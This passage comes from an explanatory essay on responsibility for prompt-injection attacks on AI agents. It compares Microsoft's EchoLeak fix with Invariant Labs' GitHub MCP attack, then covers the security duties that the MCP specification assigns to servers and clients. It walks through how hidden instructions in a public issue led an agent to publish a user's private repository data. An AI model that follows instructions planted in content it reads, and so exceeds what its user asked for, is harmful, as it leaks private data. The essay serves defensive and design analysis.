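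Each failed protection was a cause by the counterfactual test, because any one could have stopped this version of the attack. It was easier to decide who should fix the problem, since Microsoft ran the assistant and all of the protections. Microsoft treated the problem as a vulnerability in its own service in its security advisory, fixed it on its servers, and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

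Responsibility was less clear in an attack on agents that used GitHub's MCP server, which the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025. An attacker posted an issue containing hidden instructions to a user's public code repository. When the user asked an agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the instructions, collected information from the user's private repositories and published it in the public one.

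The server had returned the issue the agent requested, and the user's access token covered the private repositories. Invariant Labs therefore said the server's code was not at fault, and that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. Invariant Labs recommended limiting which repositories an agent can use in one session, which is the responsibility of the operator or user.

GitHub later added an optional lockdown mode to the server. In public repositories, this mode shows the agent only content from people with permission to change the code. So GitHub provided part of the fix even though its server hadn't broken any obvious contract.

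| Question | EchoLeak | GitHub MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Who broke a contract? | Microsoft's filters, which let through what they were meant to stop | No component clearly did |
| What caused the leak? | The email and each protection that failed | The issue, the agent's response to it and the token's broad permissions |
| Who could repair it? | Microsoft | Operators and users, with some help from GitHub |

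In the GitHub case, no single company controlled the whole pipeline. The user's application, the model and the server could each come from a different supplier, so the requirements of the protocol between them matter.

### What MCP requires of each side

The November 2025 version of the MCP specification divides the security duties for tools between the server, which provides them, and the client, the part of the user's application that calls them:

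| Party | Duties | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Check the inputs to its tools, control access, limit the number of calls and sanitise outputs | Required |
| Client | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before a call, check results before the model reads them and keep a log | Recommended |

The specification also requires applications to get the user's consent before calling a tool, but states that the protocol can't enforce its security principles.

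These duties resemble a contract, though some are too vague for a program to check. For example, the GitHub server had to sanitise its outputs, but the specification doesn't define what this means for ordinary language, and many issues are written to ask for changes. The specification also recommends, but doesn't require, that the client check the issue before the model reads it, and injection detectors are unreliable at this.

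Access control doesn't settle the matter either. Zhu and Wang point out that a valid access token doesn't show that the user's current request supports a particular action. The token in the GitHub attack was valid for every repository the agent read.

In the mail example, the server that provides the mail tool receives only a recipient and a message, so it can't tell whether the user chose that recipient. The user's application has both the original request and the proposed call, so it is in the best position to compare them and record the result. Yet most of the application's duties under MCP are recommendations. If the application sends the email without comparing them, an engineer can identify the application as a cause and ask its developer to fix it, but may not be able to show that it broke the protocol's rules.
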